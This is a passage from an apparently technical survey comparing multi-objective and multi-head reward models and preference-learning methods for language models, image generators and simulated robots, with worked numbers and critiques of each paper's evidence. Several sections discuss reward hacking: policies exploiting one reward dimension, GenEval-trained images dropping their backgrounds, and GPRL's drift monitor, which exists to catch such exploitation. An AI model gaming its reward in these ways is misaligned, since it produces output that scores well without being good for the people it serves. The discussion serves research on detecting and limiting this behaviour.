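With one plane and points at distance 1 from the centre, the formula reduces to the sine of the angle from B to A. If B is at 0°, A at 120° and C at 240°, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.87. The model therefore predicts that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a probability of 70%.

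General Preference Reinforcement Learning, or GPRL, trains a policy on these comparisons. The policy generates eight responses to each prompt. On each plane, which the paper calls a dimension, GPRL averages a response's margins against the other seven. It then normalises these averages separately for each dimension, as GDPO does, and uses their sum across dimensions as the response's advantage in GRPO.

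Averaging removes the cycles because, like a Borda count, it turns pairwise preferences into a ranking. In the example, each response wins one comparison by 0.87 and loses the other by 0.87, so all three average zero and training favours none of them. Representing cycles may make the reward model more accurate, but the policy trains only on the averages.

The main experiments used three dimensions. The paper's abstract describes weights that depend on the prompt, but in its list of settings every dimension has a weight of 1 and the component that reads the prompt is turned off. The dimensions have no labels because the model learned them from overall choices.

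### The drift monitor

GPRL also watches for a policy that has begun to exploit one dimension. Before normalising, it computes each dimension's share of the total variance among the responses. It then measures how far these shares have moved from their values at the start of training:

drift = Σ_l share_l(now) · log(share_l(now) / share_l(start))

If drift exceeds 0.2, the monitor lowers the weight of any dimension whose share of the variance has grown and raises the weights of the others. It also strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose three dimensions begin with a third of the variance each and later have 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. The drift is 0.28, so with the paper's settings the monitor changes the weights from 1, 1 and 1 to about 0.56, 1.22 and 1.22. The penalty β rises from 0.010 to 0.015.

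The shares can also change because the policy has really improved on one quality, so a change doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the reward. When Umer and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.05, the final policy did worse than with no monitor.

### Where GPRL's gain came from

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with reference responses on 805 prompts. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4 Turbo's bias toward long answers. They trained both kinds of reward model, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same preference dataset, Skywork-Reward. SPPO and GPO alternate between collecting a batch of responses and training on it.

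| Training method | Single-score reward model | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 42.55% | 39.45% |
| GPO | 40.37% | 38.98% |
| GRPO with the single score, GPRL with the other | 41.92% | 56.51% |

GPRL's 14.6-point lead is large, and it also led on three other benchmarks. But the General Preference Model did worse than a single score under both SPPO and GPO. Policies trained with it in those two methods wrote much longer answers (22% longer under SPPO), whereas GPRL's answers were 15% shorter than GRPO's. So the preference model alone can't explain the gain.

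The researchers' ablations, in which they removed or changed one part at a time, help to divide it up.

| Version, after three passes through the training data | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Single-score reward model with GRPO | 41.92% |
| General Preference Model, one dimension | 44.21% |
| Three dimensions, shared normalisation | 52.34% |
| Three dimensions, separate normalisation, no drift monitor | 52.84% |
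| Full GPRL | 56.51% |

Shared normalisation subtracts one mean from all three dimensions and divides by one standard deviation. The total is then a rescaled sum of the three scores, except when the drift monitor changes the weights. This is in effect GRPO with a single reward from a richer preference model, and it accounts for 10.4 of the 14.6 points. Keeping the dimensions separate during policy training accounts for the other 4.2.

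Even those 4.2 points are uncertain, because the tables give one score per setting and no measure of how much scores vary between runs. The drift monitor's results suggest that they vary a good deal. The run with the monitor scored 2.0 points lower than the run without it after two passes, but 3.7 points higher after three. Without the monitor, drift was only 0.04 after two passes and 0.11 after three, both below the level at which the monitor acts. Unless drift briefly crossed that level earlier, the monitor never acted in either case, and the differences in score are noise.

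The evidence for the monitor is stronger in longer training. After five passes, the policy had a win rate of 56.47% with the monitor and 47.82% without it. The unmonitored run had peaked at 55.92% after two passes, so stopping it there would have given almost the same result. But a developer needs an outside evaluation to know when to stop, while the monitor doesn't need one. The GRPO run with a single score also peaked before the third pass, so comparing the methods at the third pass somewhat exaggerates GPRL's lead. Unlike SMORM's reward-hacking tests, these experiments had no gold reward to reveal reward hacking.

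GPRL also did well with stronger starting models. With Gemma-2-9B it reached 74.31%, compared with a published 72.4% for SimPO, an offline method trained on preferences that ArmoRM labelled.

### What Proposition 2 proves

Umer and colleagues offer a theorem, Proposition 2, as the formal reason why several dimensions resist reward hacking. It compares a balanced policy with an exploitative one that does better on one dimension and worse on all the others. Let H be the exploitative policy's weighted gain on its favoured dimension, and let D be the sum of its weighted losses elsewhere. The difference between the two policies' total advantages is then:

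exploitative − balanced = H − D

The proposition's conclusion, that the exploitative policy has the lower total (H − D < 0), only restates its assumption that D > H. If a policy gains 1.5 on verbosity and loses 0.4 on each of two other dimensions, then H is 1.5 and D is 0.8, so GPRL rewards the exploit.

According to the paper, a single reward, by contrast, must always favour the exploitative policy. This follows only because the paper assumes that the single reward already scores that policy higher. A single reward equal to the sum of the dimensions would favour the balanced policy under exactly the condition stated in the proposition.

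Separate normalisation gives some protection against exploitation, because in a group of eight no response can have an advantage above 2.65 on one dimension, however extreme its raw score. But the theorem doesn't show that this limit is enough to remove the incentive to exploit, so the case for GPRL rests on its experiments.

### Separate value heads in the critic

PPO uses a value model, also called a critic, to predict how much reward the policy will go on to earn. With several rewards, the critic can have a separate head to predict each one.

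Separate value heads can help only by making the predictions easier to learn. If the predictions were perfect, splitting them would change nothing, because the expected total is the sum of the expected rewards. Suppose two heads predict 0.6 and 0.3, and the actual rewards are 0.7 and 0.1. The advantages are 0.1 and −0.2, which add up to −0.1. A single head that predicted 0.9 would give the same result, since the actual total is 0.8.

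Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested this on image generators in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture over dozens of small steps. The rewards score only the finished picture, so the critic has to predict them from the noisy image at each step. The researchers made the critic from a copy of the generator and gave it a small value head for each of three rewards. CLIP measures how well the picture matches the prompt, HPSv2.1 predicts human preferences, and GenEval checks whether the picture has the right objects, numbers and colours. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator and compared this critic with one that had a single value head for all three rewards.

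| Reward | Before training | One value head | Three value heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.290 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.344 |
| GenEval | 0.156 | 0.424 | 0.499 |

Both critics learned from the same rewards, so extra data can't explain the difference, but the scale of the rewards might. The researchers didn't rescale the rewards, although GenEval gives each picture a 0 or a 1 and the other two give graded scores. They also drew the training prompts from three sets, one for each reward, so the single head probably had to learn which scale applied to each prompt. Rescaling the rewards might have narrowed the gap.

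The comparison with GRPO, which has no critic, was closer. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the three-headed critic scored higher on CLIP and GenEval and slightly lower on HPSv2.1. On the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reached 0.924 on GenEval against GRPO's 0.771, but scored lower on HPSv2.1 (0.313 to 0.339) and slightly lower on CLIP.

Each reward also improved more slowly than when the model was trained on it alone. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 only on GenEval raised that score to 0.639. The pictures had the right objects but often plain or missing backgrounds, which GenEval doesn't check. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward restored the backgrounds. This delayed the reward hacking but didn't prevent it, and the researchers still recommend stopping training early. The benefit came from rewarding another quality, so it isn't evidence for separate value heads.

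### Separate output heads in the policy

A developer can also split the policy itself. A language model's last layer turns the backbone's features into a probability for every next token. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* describes MAH-DPO (multi-action-head DPO), which makes a copy of this layer for each objective.

The output heads start as nearly identical copies, with small random differences. Each objective has its own set of preference pairs, and a DPO loss on those pairs trains the shared backbone and that objective's head, but no other head. To generate a response, a user can select one head or average the heads' probabilities with any weights. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each output head has roughly 525 million parameters, far more than a reward head.

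The researchers compared the method with ordinary DPO trained on the pooled preference pairs and with MODPO, which gives the objectives fixed weights during training. The scores are averages over three runs, and the last column weights the heads equally.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | MODPO | MAH-DPO, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: accuracy | 72.5% | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics: engagement | 71.6% | 73.7% | 87.3% |
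| General questions: helpfulness | 0.604 | 0.618 | 0.639 |
| General questions: honesty | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.369 |
| General questions: truthfulness | 0.201 | 0.233 | 0.248 |
| Programming tutor: accuracy | 70.4% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Programming tutor: engagement | 44.6% | 36.0% | 45.1% |

The method did best on general questions, although the researchers computed those scores with their own reward models. It made mathematical explanations much more engaging, according to an AI judge, without reducing accuracy. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the tutor's engagement score by half a point and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points.

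The individual heads were very similar. In mathematics, the accuracy head scored 73.5% for accuracy and 86.7% for engagement, while the engagement head scored 72.7% and 88.4%. The accuracy head got most of the gain in engagement without any engagement pairs of its own, so the gain came mainly through the shared backbone. On general questions, the honesty head was slightly more truthful than the truthfulness head.

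One possible reason ordinary DPO gained so much less from the same pairs is that it pools them, which gives more influence to whichever objective has more pairs. MAH-DPO averages the loss within each objective before combining the averages, so an objective with few pairs in a batch still gets its full weight. Training a single-head policy with the same balanced loss would show whether the extra heads matter.

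### Separate policies mixed at the output

Liang and colleagues compared GDPO with a plain sum while testing PRISM, a method that trains a separate policy for each reward. The policies share one language model, and each has its own learned prefix, a short sequence of vectors that steers the model towards one reward. An additional negative policy learns to produce responses that do badly on any of the rewards.

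At every token, PRISM adds the policies' logits, the raw scores that become probabilities:

z = Σ_k α_k z_k − γ z_negative, where Σ_k α_k − γ = 1

Subtracting the negative policy's logits makes failures less likely. The mixture generates the training responses, and GRPO then updates each policy on its own reward. Updates to the negative policy change only its prefix, so that the shared model doesn't learn bad behaviour.

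Liang and colleagues present this as an alternative to mixing rewards, but in the exact solution the two are closely related. Leave out the negative policy, and write μ for the starting policy and η for one over the drift penalty β. The best policy for reward k is then proportional to μ · exp(η R_k). Multiplying these policies together, each raised to the power α_k, gives:

μ · exp(η Σ_k α_k R_k)

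The mixed policy is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. For example, suppose the starting policy produces A and B equally often, A scores 2 points higher for helpfulness, and B scores 1 point higher for safety. With η = 1, the helpfulness policy produces A 88% of the time, and the safety policy produces it 27% of the time. Mixing the two policies equally gives 62%, and so does training one policy on the average of the two rewards.

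PRISM's advantage over a weighted sum must therefore come from the negative policy, easier training, or the approximation made by adding logits one token at a time. PRISM also lets users change the weights after training.

On the helpfulness and harmlessness tests, PRISM averaged 3.41 on Alpaca prompts, compared with 3.26 for the best alternative. The scores were 3.65 and 3.53 on HH-RLHF, and 5.61 and 5.57 on PKU-SafeRLHF. On tool use, PRISM scored 1.4 points higher than GDPO on format and 1.3 points higher on the looser measure of accuracy, but 0.2 points lower on the stricter one.

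The largest reported gains were on science questions, where the overall score combines format, accuracy and the share of answers that satisfy both. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PRISM scored 62.7 and GDPO 45.0. Much of that gap came from formatting. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, PRISM formatted 81% of its answers correctly and GDPO 26%, while their accuracy was 33.0% and 28.4%. For a Qwen model of the same size, the paper reports an 8.0-point lead for PRISM, but one of the averages used to calculate it doesn't match the columns being averaged. Recalculating that average reduces the lead to 2.6 points. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM led the best alternative by 0.6 points.

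An ablation on tool use measured the value of separate policies more directly. Replacing them with one shared positive policy, while keeping the negative policy, reduced the format score by 1.2 points and the two accuracy measures by 1.8 and 0.9 points. Removing the negative policy reduced them slightly less, by 0.4, 1.5 and 0.6 points.

The researchers could also control the policy's behavior by changing the weights. They used three rewards, for correctness, format and length of reasoning, and gave one a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. In each case, the measure for the reward with the larger weight came out highest.

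PRISM takes more computation than the other methods. With three rewards, it runs four policies for every token, both in training and in use. They run in parallel, so responses needn't take four times as long, but memory use and arithmetic grow in proportion to the number of policies. PRISM approached its final performance after about 3,000 training steps, while the other methods needed more than 6,000. But generating responses takes several times as much computation at each step, so PRISM doesn't take less computation to train overall.

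## Control and robotics agents trained on several preferences

A robot may take hundreds of actions before anyone can judge how well it did. People therefore compare short clips of its behaviour, and the reward model scores every step. The Bradley-Terry loss compares the clips' total scores, so the reward model has to learn which steps made one clip better. Simulated robots have an advantage over chatbots for research because the simulator can compute the true return, the total of a reward that the researchers wrote but hid from the agent. Researchers can then measure directly whether a learned reward led to better behaviour.

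Most designs in this area train a separate network for each source of preferences instead of several heads on a shared backbone. Two exceptions are PrefMoE, whose experts share encoders, and a robot-navigation model with one head for rewards and one for people's reasons.

### LEMUR: a reward model for each teacher

Adikari and colleagues designed LEMUR, released in July 2026, for agents that must satisfy several people, whom they call teachers. In one task, called Cheetah, a simulated robot earns reward for running fast and loses some for the energy it uses. Teacher A gives speed a weight of 0.6 and energy a weight of 0.4, and teacher B does the reverse. Here is how they would judge two invented clips:

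| | Speed | Energy | Teacher A's total | Teacher B's total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 | 10 | −6 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Clip 2 | 6 | −2 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Teacher A picks clip 1 and teacher B picks clip 2. A single reward model fitted to both choices would score the clips equally, and the disagreement would disappear. LEMUR keeps the teachers apart in three stages:

1. The agent spends 50,000 to 100,000 steps looking for unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show a wide range of behaviour.
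2. Each teacher compares pairs of 50-step clips, and a separate network learns from that teacher's choices. The network outputs a vector with one score for each component of the reward, such as speed and energy. Weighting these scores by the teacher's priorities gives the teacher's reward.
3. Six policies train at the same time, each on a different weighted sum of the teachers' rewards. They share a store of past experience, which the algorithm rescores whenever new labels change the reward models.

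Stages 2 and 3 then repeat. A label given under weights of (0.6, 0.4) constrains only that weighted sum, not the separate scores for speed and energy, so LEMUR varies the weights slightly from question to question. The scores in one teacher's vector resemble reward heads because they come from the same network, but no label concerns just one of them. Networks for different teachers share no parameters. LEMUR produces six policies rather than a single compromise, and each teacher can choose whichever suits them best.

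The LEMUR experiments used Cheetah, a lunar lander, a hopping robot and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Formulas simulated the teachers. Each teacher answered 200 to 500 questions per round, or 3,900 in total on Cheetah, although 260 were enough for adequate policies there. On every task, LEMUR came closer than the other methods to the performance of an "oracle" trained on the teachers' true rewards. Two single-reward agents made almost no progress. One trained on the average of the teachers' learned rewards, and the other on a reward model fitted to all the labels together.

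LEMUR's comparison with a single-reward agent is weaker evidence against single rewards than it looks. LEMUR's result for each teacher is the best return from any of its six policies, so the two teachers' results can come from different policies, whereas the single-reward agent has only one. Each LEMUR policy also trains on a single number. If a policy weights the teachers equally, that number is proportional to the average that the single-reward agent trained on, so averaging alone can't explain that agent's failure. LEMUR's shared experience might explain the difference, since removing it on Cheetah reduced returns more than removing the rescoring or the initial exploration did.

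The teachers on Cheetah also disagreed less than their weights suggest. One policy in the paper, made by blending the networks of two single-teacher policies, returned 2,332 for teacher A and 1,485 for teacher B. These returns imply that, before weighting, speed added about 4,025 points and energy use subtracted about 208. Even for teacher B, speed contributed 1,610 points after weighting and energy use took away only 125, so both teachers mainly rewarded running fast. On the lunar lander, both teachers gave a weight of 0.6 to approaching the landing pad and differed only over which engine's fuel use mattered more.

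The earlier method PbMORL is a fairer comparison because it also trained six policies but pooled the teachers' labels in one reward network. The researchers compared the two sets of policies by hypervolume, which is the size of the region of returns, above a reference point, that at least one policy can match or beat. With two rewards and a reference point of (0, 0), policies that return (3, 1) and (1, 3) each cover an area of 3 and overlap in an area of 1, so their hypervolume is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

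| Task | LEMUR's hypervolume compared with PbMORL's | Correlation with true reward, LEMUR | Correlation with true reward, PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | +1% | – | – |
| Hopping robot | +62% | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Cheetah | −1% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Drawer closing | −21% | 0.52 | 0.23 |

On the hopping robot, separate networks gave much more accurate rewards and better policies, and this is the only difference that clearly exceeds the variation between runs. On Cheetah, where the teachers largely agreed, pooling their labels did little harm to the reward model. LEMUR still did better than PbMORL on Cheetah when a single policy had to serve both teachers. Its best policy scored 4,886, compared with 3,313 for PbMORL's best, on a measure that gives two-thirds of the weight to the worse-off teacher.

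Two of the researchers also acted as teachers on Cheetah, each labelling 200 pairs in under 30 minutes. One preferred fast running and the other preferred calm, low-effort movement. Training on only the first person's choices produced long, bounding strides, while training on only the second's produced a low, crouched gait that covered less ground. The researchers judged that a LEMUR policy balanced the two preferences, but they show only pictures of its movement and report no measured returns.

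### When people can't compare two options

LEMUR needs to know which teacher gave each label. In a paper that also appeared in July 2026, Drago and colleagues studied a harder case, in which one person has several objectives in mind and never says which of them decided a choice. Let δ_i be option A's advantage over option B on objective i. The researchers extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each of four possible answers a score:

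- A is better: Σ δ_i / 2
- B is better: −Σ δ_i / 2
- Equally good: α
- Can't compare: γ · √(Σ (δ_i − average δ)²) + β

The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. α and β represent how readily the person generally gives the last two answers, and γ represents how sensitive they are to conflict. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. If A is better by 3 on both speed and safety, the model predicts "A is better" with 88% probability. If A is better by 3 on speed and worse by 3 on safety, it predicts "can't compare" with 70% probability.

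The extra answer, "can't compare", makes the model harder to fit. It is equally likely whether A is faster and B safer or the other way round, so advantages of (3, −3) and (−3, 3) both give a loss of 0.36. Halfway between them, at (0, 0), the loss is 1.54, because the model then predicts "equally good". Training can therefore get stuck in the wrong local minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, the loss is non-convex for any model, not just theirs, that treats large conflicts as incomparable and behaves sensibly in the other extreme cases. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of "can't compare" answers and doesn't shrink with more data.

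The method can still work well with two objectives. The researchers describe a procedure that finds the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems. If the learned model predicts people's answers perfectly, every policy that is best for some weighting of the learned rewards is also best for some weighting of the true ones. But the model may miss policies near the extremes if it underestimates how strongly the objectives conflict.

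The problem is harder with three objectives. Policies trained with nearly equal weights are still Pareto-optimal, but the guarantee weakens as the weights become more unequal. In the worst case, the bound allows another policy to be better on all three objectives by up to a quarter of the widest range of any one objective. There is no known efficient way to find the best fit.

With four or more objectives, the model can no longer meet two basic conditions with the same value of γ. "Can't compare" should be the most likely answer in every extreme conflict, and it should be less likely than a clear preference whenever one option is better on every objective. For four objectives, the first condition requires γ to be above 0.577 and the second requires it to be below 0.577.

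These results are theoretical and illustrated in a small grid world, so they don't measure any gain from human labels. They assume that the number of objectives is known and that rewards are linear in known features. They also assume that people answer "can't compare" because their objectives conflict. If someone gave that answer because a clip was confusing, the model would learn a conflict that doesn't exist.

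### Asking people for their reasons

People can often say why they prefer one clip to another. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Nayak, Shaik and colleagues used such reasons to train a second head. Their simulated off-road robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People labelled 350 pairs of trajectories, choosing the better one in each pair and ticking reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

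Both heads share a small network with one hidden layer. The reward head scores each step and learns from the choices through a Bradley-Terry loss. The reason head averages the network's features over the preferred trajectory and predicts the probability that people ticked each reason. If they ticked "safe clearance" but not "shorter path", and the head predicted probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, its loss would be −log 0.8 − log 0.7 = 0.58. The full loss adds 0.2 times this reason loss to the preference loss, along with a small penalty for rewards that are large or change abruptly between steps.

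The policy trains on the ordinary task reward plus a small multiple of the reward head's score. The reason head does not directly affect that score, so, like SMORM's attribute heads, it can help only by improving the shared features.

In one comparison, adding the learned human reward raised the rate of reaching the goal safely from 67.5% to 77.5%. The researchers then tested what each part of the loss contributed. Three people also compared trajectories without knowing which policy had produced them.

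| Weight of human reward | Reward model's training | Success | Obstacle clearance | Chosen in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Choices only | 66.7% | 1.82 | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 1.90 | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | Choices and smoothness penalty | 75.0% | 1.80 | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | All three | 78.3% | 1.99 | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Choices only | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 2.01 | 66.6% |
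| 0.2 | Choices and smoothness penalty | 81.7% | 2.05 | 81.8% |
| 0.2 | All three | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80.0% |

In blind comparisons, people clearly preferred policies trained on both choices and reasons to those trained on choices alone. But the smoothness penalty, which needs no extra labels, did at least as well, and adding reasons to it didn't make people like the policies more. With only 315 training pairs, a second loss may help mainly by keeping the reward model from overfitting. Adding reasons did increase the distance from obstacles in every comparison, which fits "safe clearance" being one of the reasons people could select.

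The differences in success rate are small. The averages and standard deviations are consistent with two training runs of 30 trials each. If they were calculated that way, the gap between 81.7% and 73.3% is five trials out of 60.

### MAGPIE: a reward model for each member of a team

Judging a whole team is hard when its members do different jobs. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (August 2026), Mu, Luan and colleagues give each agent its own teacher, who compares clips by what that agent contributed. Their method, MAGPIE, trains a separate reward network for each agent and adds up the outputs. The whole team then trains on this sum with QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperating agents.

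The teachers were simple rules that labelled 300 pairs per agent in each round. Three of the tasks were small navigation games. In one, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding, and in another, a stationary speaker had to direct a moving listener to the right landmark. The fourth task simulated a mobile-phone production line with one agent each for circuit boards, assembly and testing.

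On all four tasks, MAGPIE's returns were comparable to those of QMIX trained on the true, hand-written reward, though it learned slightly more slowly and finished marginally lower in the landmark game. It matched QMIX with up to six agents.

MAGPIE also beat two methods that learn from one overall judgment of the team. But whenever the teachers disagreed about a pair, the researchers gave those methods a random label, to imitate a person overwhelmed by information. If three teachers each chose at random, they would disagree on 75% of pairs. A real judge could probably resolve some disagreements easily, such as when one agent did slightly better but another caused a collision. The comparison shows that random labels are harmful, but not how well people can judge teams.

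Mu and colleagues also prove that a policy that maximises the summed reward is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could improve the team's true return by changing only its own behaviour. The proof assumes that a teacher prefers an agent's new behaviour exactly when it raises the whole team's return, which is the hardest thing for a teacher to know. An equilibrium can also fall short of the best possible return. Suppose two robots earn 10 points if both use the left door, 5 if both use the right door and nothing if they split up. Both using the right door is an equilibrium, because neither robot can gain by switching alone.

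In the production-line task, the circuit-board agent's teacher followed rules based on the output of the whole line, overflows at the next stage, and the agent's own work. These are largely the same quantities that make up the true reward, so someone who can write such rules has already done much of the reward design that preferences are supposed to replace.

### HERON: ranking signals by importance

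*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes HERON, an earlier method built around rule-based preferences. An expert only ranks the available signals by importance. HERON then compares two trajectories on the most important signal. If they differ by more than a margin, set at one standard deviation, the better one wins. Otherwise HERON moves to the next signal, and it discards pairs that are still tied after the last signal.

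For traffic lights, the expert might rank queue length above waiting time. With margins of 5 cars and 10 seconds, queues of 20 and 22 cars count as a tie, so the label favors a 40-second wait over a 60-second one. Unlike a threshold rule that combines head scores, HERON uses the ranking only to create the labels. It then trains an ordinary reward model with one score, so it is not a multi-head method.

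The main test used a simulated grid of four traffic lights, with no human labels beyond a ranking of six feedback signals. HERON did better than weighted sums of the signals, for which the researchers tried ten patterns of weights. It also did better than a policy trained directly on the reward used for the final evaluation. No other reward could match that evaluation more closely, so HERON's learned reward may simply have been easier to train on. In a separate test, changing which signal ranked second changed the policy's behaviour accordingly, so people could control the policy through the ranking.

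The margins can create circular preferences. Suppose three trajectories have queues of 0, 4 and 8 cars and waits of 60, 40 and 20 seconds. The second beats the first and the third beats the second on waiting time, but the first beats the third on queue length. HERON's reward model gives each trajectory a single score, so it must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong.

### What simulated teachers can't show about people

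Simulated teachers answer using much the same quantities that researchers later use to measure success. In LEMUR's tests, each teacher's true reward was a weighted sum of known components, and the reward networks had the same form. High returns show that the algorithm can recover preferences of this kind, but not that people's preferences take that form or that anyone would want the resulting robot. For example, a teacher that scores only speed and energy use would not penalize a fast, efficient gait that looks dangerous.

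Adding random mistakes makes the teachers only a little more realistic. LEMUR still performed reasonably well when the researchers flipped up to 15% of the labels. Two people with identical tastes who made random mistakes at that rate would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 75% of pairs, close to the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors. That makes the amount of noise plausible, but real people's mistakes are unlikely to be purely random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but if most people are drawn to lively movement, collecting more labels only teaches the reward model that bias more precisely.

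Simulated teachers also separate qualities more cleanly than people do. A formula for energy use measures only energy use, while a person asked to judge only energy use may still give a lower rating to a robot that falls over. In HelpSteer2, for example, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness are nearly identical. Experiments with simulated teachers can therefore exaggerate how much distinct information separate reward models would get from people.

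LEMUR's teachers might choose between two clips with speed weighted at 0.55, and then choose again with speed weighted at 0.65. Questions like these would make little sense to a person. A version of LEMUR without these weights still learned a compromise on Cheetah, but its returns were lower and varied more between runs.

A perfectly consistent teacher causes a problem for methods that add rewards together, such as MAGPIE. The reward model can keep lowering its Bradley-Terry loss by spreading its scores further apart, so the size of the scores depends on details such as how long training lasts. An agent whose reward model has larger scores then counts for more in the team's total. With human teachers, inconsistent answers limit the size of the scores.

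## Comparing several heads with one reward on equal terms

Multi-head reward models usually differ from the single-head models they beat in more than the number of heads. SMORM and Pragma-VL had extra labels, and ArmoRM had a further round of training on about a million choices. To isolate the effect of the heads, an experiment has to keep everything else the same: the backbone and its starting weights, the prompts and responses, the information in the labels, and the tuning effort. If the experiment compares policies, they also need the same amount of training and the same limits on drift.

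Any of these can move a score by several points. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models, all with a single score and a Bradley-Terry loss, and tested them on the benchmark of the same name. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing gets 25%. Some of the models started from Tulu 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI.

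| What changed | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights: Llama 3.1 8B before or after instruction training | 64.9 | 72.8 |
| Preference data for Tulu 3 8B: one dataset, or that dataset and another | 63.5 | 68.2 |
| Learning rate and number of passes for Tulu 3 8B, same data | 49.8 | 63.5 |

The comparison also depends on which single-head method is used as the baseline. Zhang and colleagues compare SMORM with several single-head methods, all using the same 7B backbone and the same 40,000 comparisons. The single-head methods' scores on the original RewardBench range from 62.8 to 76.4.

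"The same label information" can mean the same labels or the same annotation time. A researcher testing the architecture should combine the attribute labels into one target and train the single head on that. A developer deciding how to spend an annotation budget should instead compare an hour of attribute labelling with an hour of overall choices. Several heads could do no better than one in the first comparison but still do better in the second, if attribute labels turn out to be cheaper or more reliable.

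Papers also tend to conflate three outcomes. Accuracy is how often the reward model ranks fixed responses correctly. Policy quality is how good the policy's responses are after training. Resistance to reward hacking is whether real quality keeps rising along with the learned reward. Researchers who report only the best checkpoint from each run can miss reward hacking, because they leave out any later decline in quality.

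### HelpSteer2-Preference: ratings and choices on the same responses

The closest thing to a matched comparison is Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al., ICLR 2025), which has both attribute ratings and direct choices for the same prompts and responses. The researchers started every reward model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tried the same three learning rates for each.

They also introduced a "scaled" Bradley-Terry loss that uses the strength of each choice:

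loss = −m log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here m is 1 if annotators found the chosen response slightly better, 2 if better and 3 if much better. The older margin loss puts m inside the logistic function instead. Suppose annotators found A much better than B, and the model already scores A higher by 1. The scaled loss is 0.94, while the margin loss is 2.13, which is a heavy penalty for a correct prediction.

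| Reward model | Labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Five heads, regression | Ratings on five attributes | 92.4 |
| One head, regression | Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| One head, ordinary Bradley-Terry | Choices | 91.5 |
| One head, scaled Bradley-Terry | Choices and their strength | 92.7 |
| One head, regression and then scaled Bradley-Terry | Helpfulness ratings, choices and their strength | 93.7 |
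| The same, with extrapolated weights | The same | 94.1 |

The first two rows are the cleanest test of several heads, because both use the same responses and the same loss. The five-head model did slightly worse, even though it had more label information. It also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose the weights for its five scores by searching on RewardBench itself, trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

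The 0.6-point gap is too small to show that extra heads do harm. At 93% accuracy on 2,985 pairs, the standard error is about 0.5 points even before accounting for how RewardBench averages its categories. The five-head model also scored higher in the hard chat category, 85.5 to 84.2. But the result is good evidence that HelpSteer2's extra ratings didn't improve the features much, which is unsurprising because its helpfulness and correctness ratings are nearly identical. Separate heads would be more likely to help on a dataset with many conflicts between helpfulness and safety.

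The final model scored 94.1, which put it at the top of a leaderboard of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. It has a single head that gives one score. The researchers trained it on helpfulness ratings, then on choices, and then moved the weights further in the direction they had moved during the second stage. They tried nearly 30 step sizes for this last step, so some of the final 0.4 points may be luck.

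The second stage helped because the choices contained new information. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with choices derived from the old ratings, the score was 92.9, no better than after the first stage. Removing 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench's lowered the 93.7 to 93.3, which gives an idea of how stable these scores are.

The comparison between regression and Bradley-Terry training is less well matched than the one between five heads and one head. Regression training made two passes through all of HelpSteer2, while Bradley-Terry training made one pass through the 6,766 pairs left after the researchers dropped those with near-ties or wide disagreement. They concluded that the two losses do about equally well, provided the Bradley-Terry version accounts for how strongly people preferred one response over the other.

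### Fine-Grained RLHF: an early test on policies

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared trained policies directly. The policy, a small language model called T5-large, answered questions using supplied passages. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each of these three kinds of error and used a weighted sum of their rewards in PPO. The baseline used one reward model trained on the same annotators' overall preferences between whole answers.

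Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question, so the comparison is fair in terms of annotation time. In a human evaluation on 200 test questions, annotators rated the policy with three rewards better overall on 61 (30.5%) and worse on 49 (24.5%), with 45% tied. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than a quarter of the time. The three-reward policy had a clearer lead on completeness, with 19.5% wins and 9.5% losses. Wu and colleagues also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in its answers.

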